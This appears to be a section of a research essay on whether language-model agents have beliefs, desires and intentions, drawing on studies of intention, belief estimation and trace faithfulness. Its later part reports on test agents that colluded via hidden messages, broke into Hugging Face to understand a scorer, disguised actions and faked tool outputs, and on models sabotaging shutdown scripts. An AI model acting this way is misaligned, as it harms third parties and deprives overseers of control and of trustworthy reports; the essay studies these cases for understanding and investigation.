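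One argument is that the sentences in an agent's memory do what philosophers say beliefs and desires do. New observations change them, they combine to produce plans, and the plans guide behaviour. On this view, the agent's beliefs and desires cause its actions, and researchers can find them without interpreting the model's activations. If deleting a sentence about a party from the agent's memory stopped it from inviting guests, that sentence would pass the interventionist test for being a cause.

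How much control a stored sentence has depends on the surrounding software, as the comparison with belief-desire-intention programs showed. The argument also depends on the sentences meaning something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, claiming that an output has literal meaning only if there are certain intentions behind it, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. If they are right, a sentence in the agent's memory can still influence its next action, but it is hard to see how it could be a belief about a party.

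### Beliefs that belong to a character

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chatbot's apparent beliefs and desires belong to a character it is playing. They use the game of twenty questions, in which the model says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. This happens because the model was playing the part of someone who had chosen an object at the start, as a human player would, without choosing one itself.

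On this view, the character's beliefs and desires describe what the model writes but don't produce it, much as Hamlet's wish for revenge doesn't move the actor's arm. The description can still be useful. A model playing a character who fears being shut down may send the emails such a character would send, and those emails have the same effect on the recipient whether the fear belongs to the model or only to the character.

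Role play explains a language model's apparent desires better than its apparent beliefs. An actor can play a murderer without wanting anyone dead, but someone who improvises a convincing doctor for an hour has to know some medicine. A model likewise needs accurate information to play a competent character, so some of its beliefs may be its own even if its desires are only the character's.

### A definition of intention

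Shanahan has also warned against applying words such as "believes" and "intends" to these systems. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, respond with a definition of intention that researchers can test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be at least as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed to follow.

Formally, an agent that follows policy π (a rule for choosing actions) intends a set of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

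expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y fixed as π would have made it

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the inequality. Any outcome in such a set counts as intended. The full definition also allows the outcomes to be fixed in some circumstances and not others, because an agent may bring about an outcome in one situation that would have happened anyway in another.

In one of their cases, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the payment is worth 100 to him, the garage is worth 40, and he doesn't care about the car. Then lighting the fire is worth 60 to him.

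| Guaranteed even without the fire | Value of not lighting it | Did Bob intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – |
| The insurance payment | 100 | Yes |
| The destruction of Alice's car | 0 | No |
| Both | 100 | Only the payment, which is enough by itself |

The definition also covers means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to resist being switched off on the way, because it could skip either step if its result were guaranteed.

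The definition works less well for Larry, who wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda from Gus the Barber. Suppose the haircut is worth 10 to him, the soda is worth 6, and making the trip lowers the total by 5, so that going is worth 11. A guarantee of the haircut or the soda alone would not make staying at home as good as going, but a guarantee of both, worth 16, would. By this definition Larry intended to get both, but in Davidson's story he went only for the haircut. An agent that maximises utility acts on everything it values, so the definition can't account for a desire that the agent has but that plays no part in its action. We could leave the soda out of Larry's utility, but we would need to know which desire had moved him before applying the definition.

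Whether an agent intends an outcome depends on what the agent believes about causes and effects. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when, out of nervousness, he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend this death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. The climber with the rope is a harder case, since he knows what loosening his hold will do. The definition applies only to decisions, so it does not cover the climber, whose hand opens without one.

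Because an agent's utilities and picture of the world are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test. The researcher guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. The test agrees with the definition if the agent always maximises its expected utility, however its environment changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

They apply the test to a program trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When other researchers put the coin right in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. They also apply the test to GPT-4, which they told to make a user say "banana". It steered the conversation toward yellow fruit, stopped once the user had said the word, and carried on if the user said "apple" instead.

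The test can also fail, as another example shows. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text so that the user would know how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user had this knowledge. Interventions on a model usually consist of words, so this problem will be common. Even when the test succeeds, it identifies an outcome that the behaviour depends on, but doesn't establish that any single internal state represents that outcome.

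### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested the interpretationist idea on a large scale in September 2026. They gave nine models cases that depend on an unknown fact with two possible answers: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a given player in the deduction game Werewolf is the werewolf, or which of two versions of a survey experiment would produce the higher result. There were 500 cases of each kind, and the models answered 16 questions about each case. They had to estimate the probability, in different forms, in three of the questions and make a decision, such as whether to test the patient, in the other thirteen.

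Twelve of the decisions used four thresholds, each presented in three ways. For example, a model might have to act if the probability was above one third, decide whether to take a bet that gains two points if the answer is yes and loses one if it is no, or treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. An agent that maximises expected points would make the same choice in all three versions.

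Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j, they assumed

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

where logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)) and βⱼ is positive. A stronger belief therefore always makes a yes more likely. The ratio of α to β sets the threshold, the belief at which yes and no are equally likely, and β sets how sharply the choice changes around it. With a threshold of one third and a β of 4, for instance, a belief of 0.5 gives a 94% chance of yes, and a belief of 0.2 gives 6%.

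The researchers estimated α and β from some of the cases. In new cases, they worked out z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions remained accurate for kinds of case and forms of question that the researchers had not used to estimate α and β. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers together.

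Weaker models were much harder to predict. They often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another form. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models in the study, came closest to the thresholds in its instructions.

This is good evidence that the strongest models have beliefs in the interpretationist's sense, at least about questions like these. But a simple calculator that scored each patient's risk and compared the score with the stated threshold would pass too. An interpretationist might accept that the calculator has a very limited belief. Herrmann and Levinstein would want to find z inside the model, change it and see all 16 answers change together. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept their results and still deny that the models believe anything. The study gives little evidence about desires, because the prompts usually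 told the models which errors were worse.

### When an agent acts against its estimated beliefs

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, estimated an agent's beliefs and values separately to find out whether its bad moves came from false beliefs, bad preferences or a failure to act on its beliefs and preferences.

The agent, gpt-oss-20b, moved around a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. It had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, reasoned in writing, and moved one cell left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs on a single layout. They used probes to estimate the agent's beliefs about its position, the key and the door, and inverse reinforcement learning to estimate its values. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the values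 that would best explain an agent's choices.

They then calculated the agent's expected regret, which is how much value it lost, on average, compared with an agent that knew the true state. Expected regret has two parts:

expected regret = belief-action gap + value of information

The belief-action gap is how much the agent lost by not choosing the best action given its own beliefs. The value of information is how much more it could have gained by learning the true state before choosing.

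Suppose an agent gives state 1 a probability of 0.7 and state 2 a probability of 0.3. Going left is worth 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and going right is worth the reverse. The agent goes right, which is worth 0.3 on average given its beliefs. An agent that knew the state would always get 1, so the expected regret is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Going left was worth 0.7 given the agent's beliefs, so the belief-action gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The value of information is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the agent had gone left, its expected regret would have been 0.3 and its belief-action gap zero, because left was the best choice given its beliefs.

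The table gives the averages before and after reasoning. For the "before" figures, the researchers made the agent move without writing anything. The last two columns cover 762 decisions in states that were not in the probes' training data.

| | All, before | All, after | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
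| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

Reasoning seems to have brought the agent's moves closer to its beliefs, even though the beliefs became less certain. The probe identified the agent's exact position in 34.8% of new states before reasoning and 13.1% after. The later probe read the last three tokens of the reasoning, where the activations may mostly concern the next move, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the agent had lost track of its position.

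The estimated values are less reliable. They predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while random guessing among the four possible moves would be right 25% of the time. A gap appears whenever the agent's move differs from the one the estimated values favour, so errors in those values look like failures to act on beliefs. The gap may have narrowed after reasoning partly because those moves were easier to fit.

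Three moves are easier to interpret because doing so doesn't require the estimated values. In each, the agent walked into a wall, although when the researchers asked, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Aristotle might have said that the agent had the knowledge without using it. But the researchers asked in a separate run, so the agent may have noticed the wall only when asked.

### How the choice settles

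The researchers also interrupted the reasoning in 1,276 decisions and forced the agent to choose a move. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The agent typically committed to a move 49% of the way through, after changing its preferred move six times on average. It committed later in longer traces.

If beliefs drive choices, a change in the agent's preferred move should follow a change in its beliefs. To test this, the researchers asked the agent at successive points in 46 decisions whether there was a wall in each of the four directions, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of the six answers going from wrong to right or from right to wrong. All six answers stayed correct in 66 of the 161 changes from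 a good move to a worse one.

Corrected beliefs about the immediate surroundings therefore explain few of the changes. Other beliefs might explain more. To choose a route, the agent has to work out which way leads to the key, and none of the six questions was about that. In Aristotle's coat example, the man's reasoning shows him what to do first but adds no new facts about the room he is in.

Changing the trace had a large effect on the agent's choice of move. The researchers took the prompt from one decision and added the beginning of the reasoning from another, in which the agent had made a different move. The agent then gave that move a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and the original move only 0.13 to 0.17, even when they transplanted only the first tenth of the reasoning. Inserting a single sentence that named another move, written as if the agent had rechecked the grid, also usually changed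 the choice.

Steering the model by adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as adding a random vector of equal size. Replacing all the activations at one layer with those from another decision, for up to twelve tokens at the end of the reasoning, produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

Changing the text also changes the activations at every token that follows, so these results don't show that text rather than activations controls the agent. Okcu and colleagues steered only the last few tokens of the reasoning, and the agent could still read everything before them. Esakkiraja and colleagues, who steered their models throughout the output, changed many more choices. Okcu and colleagues also had no vector known to work in this model, so they couldn't check that their method could succeed. Their results come from one model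 in one small grid, with a few kinds of edit.

### The trace as a place to hold a belief

An agent's beliefs and intentions might be partly in its written reasoning, so the claim that the reasoning causes its actions may not conflict with the claim that its beliefs and intentions do. For example, someone who forgets what is on their shopping list but shops from it still buys what they meant to buy, and changing the list changes what they bring home.

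Smolin and Wilder have evidence that a trace can hold a belief in this way. They took 30 cases of each kind, had two models begin reasoning about each case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each beginning. About half the variation in a model's answers about a case came from differences between the beginnings. The answers also predicted the model's decisions better when both followed the same beginning. Since the prompt and the model were the same every time, these effects had to come from the text of the beginning, so part of what the model believed about the case was in its reasoning and specific to a single run.

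The transplants in the grid fit this explanation. Before the commitment point, 68% of the sentences in the agent's reasoning were about reading the grid. A transplanted beginning probably gave the agent a false picture of where it was, and the agent relied on it even though the correct grid was still in its prompt.

A written plan also does some of what Bratman expects of an intention. Without the inserted sentence, the agent changed its preferred move less and less often as it reasoned. But even when the agent gave its eventual move a probability of at least 0.95, inserting the sentence changed its choice 62.5% of the time. A person who seemed to remember rechecking the map might also reconsider, so a fairer test of commitment would insert a bad reason for changing course.

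A sentence's other effects also matter. If writing "the door is open" in the trace changed the agent's route, its answers about the door and the bets it would accept, the sentence would be functioning as a belief. The sentence that Okcu and colleagues inserted named a move, and they measured only the agent's move, so the agent may have followed the sentence as an instruction.

A model's writing can't contain all of its beliefs. In the study by Bürger and colleagues, the patient's sex influenced diagnoses through the model's written reasoning, even though that reasoning almost never gave sex as a factor. Written reasoning and the model's beliefs, desires and intentions are competing explanations when the reasoning states one reason and the model acts on something it never wrote down.

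## Finding an agent's motive after a real incident

Okcu and colleagues could stop their agent mid-decision and give it the reasoning from another decision. An investigator of a real incident starts after the agent has acted, and often has only logs and reasoning traces. METR had to work this way when it investigated an attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had locked away the main model. Google DeepMind researchers studying why models resist being shut down, however, could rerun a model with a different prompt.

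### What METR had to work with

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent's task in the test, ExploitGym, is to retrieve a piece of data called a flag by exploiting a known vulnerability in a program. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

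The main outside account of the agents' reasons is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its raw reasoning trace. To find out how much was missing, they had AI agents look for the source of 100 randomly chosen messages, and the AI agents found the exact action behind 93 of them.

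Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read, so METR had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search them for particular kinds of behaviour, rate the passages it found and write up its conclusions. The investigators spot-checked this work and read selected passages themselves.

### Why agents with the flag kept going

ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. More than a day before the attack began, they already had what they needed to submit.

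The agents didn't submit the flag they already had because the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to believe that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting that flag.

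This history is the best evidence for METR's conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, since agents that only wanted answers could have stopped looking once they had them. Agents also warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, because they thought a transcript showing it too early would give them away. Some left behind scripts to report what the scoring program did after they had submitted, when they could no longer benefit. This behavior fits agents trying to get past a scorer much better than agents trying to steal answers.

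A stolen solution might still have shown the agents how to get the flag legitimately, but many were already very confident that their task had no legitimate solution.

METR also had GPT-5.6 Sol list the reasons in the traces of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
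| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts only weakly indicate whether the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer or find solutions. When the model assigned each agent one main motive, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. The order would reverse if more than 15 of the agents in the first group belonged in the second. That many errors are possible because METR had no time to check the classifications in detail. Some agents in the second group could also belong in the first, since an agent might want records of other runs in order to learn about the scorer.

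METR says only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer, and it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones. It also found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. One of the main agents coordinating the attack reasoned that earlier agents' logs might contain something new even if all those agents had failed. An agent like that may have no more specific motive.

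### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, describes the motive differently. In this account, the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Fortune (2026) had given a similar explanation in July, that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

According to both reports, the agents wanted to pass without doing the task as intended. The reports differ over what the agents hoped to find, and METR's version fits the behaviour better. OpenAI itself found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records so that the evaluator wouldn't think they had cheated. An agent that thought a stolen answer was enough would have had no reason to do that.

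If METR is right, telling the agents that nothing would check how they got the flag might have prevented the attack, although they would then have cheated on the test. Telling them this would have helped less if they were looking for solutions.

OpenAI also reviewed old traces from the training of the models involved. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. The traces showed that agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch over part of a training run that contributed to the main model. Training is therefore a plausible remote cause of the attack, but this doesn't help to choose between the two motives, because a model that had learned to look for shortcuts might want either solutions or a way past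 the scorer.

Comparing the tasks comes closer to an experiment. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Being stuck very probably led agents to the board. However, agents with hard tasks may have worked for longer, and OpenAI found that participation in the board could rise with the amount of reasoning, so the effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate.

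After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the software and system prompt that OpenAI uses in its products could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. This intervention changed the software and the prompt together. It shows that the behaviour depends heavily on the setup, but it doesn't show what the agents were trying to achieve.

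### What the records can't show

METR could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. It therefore could not find out whether an agent would still have joined if it had known the truth about the scorer, which the interventionist test requires.

Puduppully and colleagues name METR's investigation as an example of work that assumes traces are faithful, or at least reliably related to how a model reached its output. The objection is a serious one, because models often leave out hints that changed their answers, and sentences about survival had almost no effect in the blackmail scenario. It weakens METR's claim that agents wanted to help their "peers" more than it weakens the conclusion about the scorer, which also rests on what the agents did. Some agents took part in experiments that risked ruining their own runs, and wrote that this would help the group.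 But other agents had asked them to, sometimes insistently, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents who took part may have been following requests and describing this as altruism.

Readers of METR's report see only a small selection of the traces. OpenAI limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts from the reasoning, and METR paraphrased others. GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had taken part in the attack, chose most of the passages that the investigators read. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, when an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the model's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model misrepresented some of what it read.

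METR had the raw reasoning traces rather than the summaries that commercial models provide. Those summaries can leave out a motive stated in the reasoning.

The agents also influenced one another. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, and they read the same messages, so 97 agents that mention the scorer are not 97 independent pieces of evidence. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. An agent may write that it needs to understand the scorer because it faces that problem itself, or because it has just read a message saying so. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." We can't tell from the logs whether it would have continued alone.

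### Rewording the prompt

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a simple task and warned them that their machine might shut down before they finished. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 such trials with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and went on with the task, which looks like an attempt to survive.

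Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, a brief 2025 investigation, considered a more ordinary explanation than self-preservation for why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. The researchers read the model's reasoning and concluded that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. If so, it put finishing the task ahead of allowing the shutdown because nobody had told it clearly which came first. The researchers then stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, and the resistance stopped.

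The result of the rewording is better evidence than the traces alone, because it doesn't depend on whether the traces were faithful. What Gemini wrote about finishing its task could have been a rationalisation. The rewording also tested the explanation, since a sentence about priorities should have made little difference if Gemini had been determined to survive whatever its instructions.

The agent may still have a weaker wish to survive, which could give way to a clear order. The added sentence also made two changes at once. It settled which instruction took priority and made the order to allow shutdown more forceful. Ward and colleagues had the same problem when a sentence they added to a prompt did more than guarantee an outcome.

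It is also unclear whether ambiguity explains what other models do. Palisade Research told models that they "MUST" allow themselves to be shut down and that this took priority over every other instruction. OpenAI's reasoning models often disabled the shutdown script anyway. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* adds that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt. Developers generally intend the system prompt to outrank the user's message, so a model that was only unsure about priorities should have obeyed the instruction more often when it was there.

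Even if Google DeepMind's explanation is right, Gemini had a purpose in resisting shutdown, which was to finish the task. Researchers could test this explanation by telling Gemini that another system will finish the task if Gemini shuts down. If Gemini then stops resisting, its motive was probably to finish the task. If it keeps resisting, survival becomes a more plausible motive.

### Checks an investigator can add

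The simplest check is to compare what an agent wrote with what it did. One agent in the Hugging Face incident considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked for permission on the message board. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get into a system. The first agent wrote that it would not send the email, and according to METR it seems not to have sent it. In another case, an agent wrote that it would honour a promise to run an experiment that would probably make its own task fail. METR's analysis doesn't make clear whether it ran the experiment, so what it wrote is much weaker evidence that it was willing to sacrifice itself.

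The record of actions can be false too. In at least 96 of the transcripts, an agent had faked the recorded output of tool calls, though the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests. METR saw no sign that agents had manipulated their reasoning in the same way. Investigators should therefore compare a trace with records the agent could not change, such as the logs of the company it attacked.

Resampling could test METR's main conclusion directly. An investigator would resample 100 times from just before the agent decides to join the attack, then change the transcript to say that the scorer checks only the flag and resample another 100 times. If the agent joined in 80 of the first set and 20 of the second (invented numbers), its belief about the scorer would have changed the probability of joining by 0.60. The two counts should be much closer if the agent had mainly wanted solutions.

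The investigator would have to remove the belief everywhere it appears in a long transcript, which might be hundreds of places, because the model could pick it up again from any that were missed. The investigator can observe the agent's first choice without recreating its environment, but to follow the agent further they would have to simulate Hugging Face and hundreds of other agents. OpenAI could run this test because it still has the main model in restricted storage. METR had access only to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents and might have acted for different reasons than the main model.

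An easier way to address the reader's bias would be to have a second reader, human or AI, classify each agent's motive from its actions, without seeing its reasoning. If the result was again about 60% to 30%, it would no longer depend on the agents' descriptions of themselves.

All of this takes longer than six days. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would also examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

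### How training affects the evidence

If a developer rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave bad motives out of its trace while still acting on them. METR says OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning traces, and suggests this may be why the agents worked hard to disguise their actions but seemed unconcerned about a scorer reading their thoughts. One of them wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Their apparent lack of concern makes deliberate concealment in these traces less likely.

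The reasoning traces can still be incomplete. Puduppully and colleagues point out that some prominent published training methods reward correct answers and correct formatting, regardless of the reasoning's content. Such training gives a model no incentive to hide its motives or to report them accurately.
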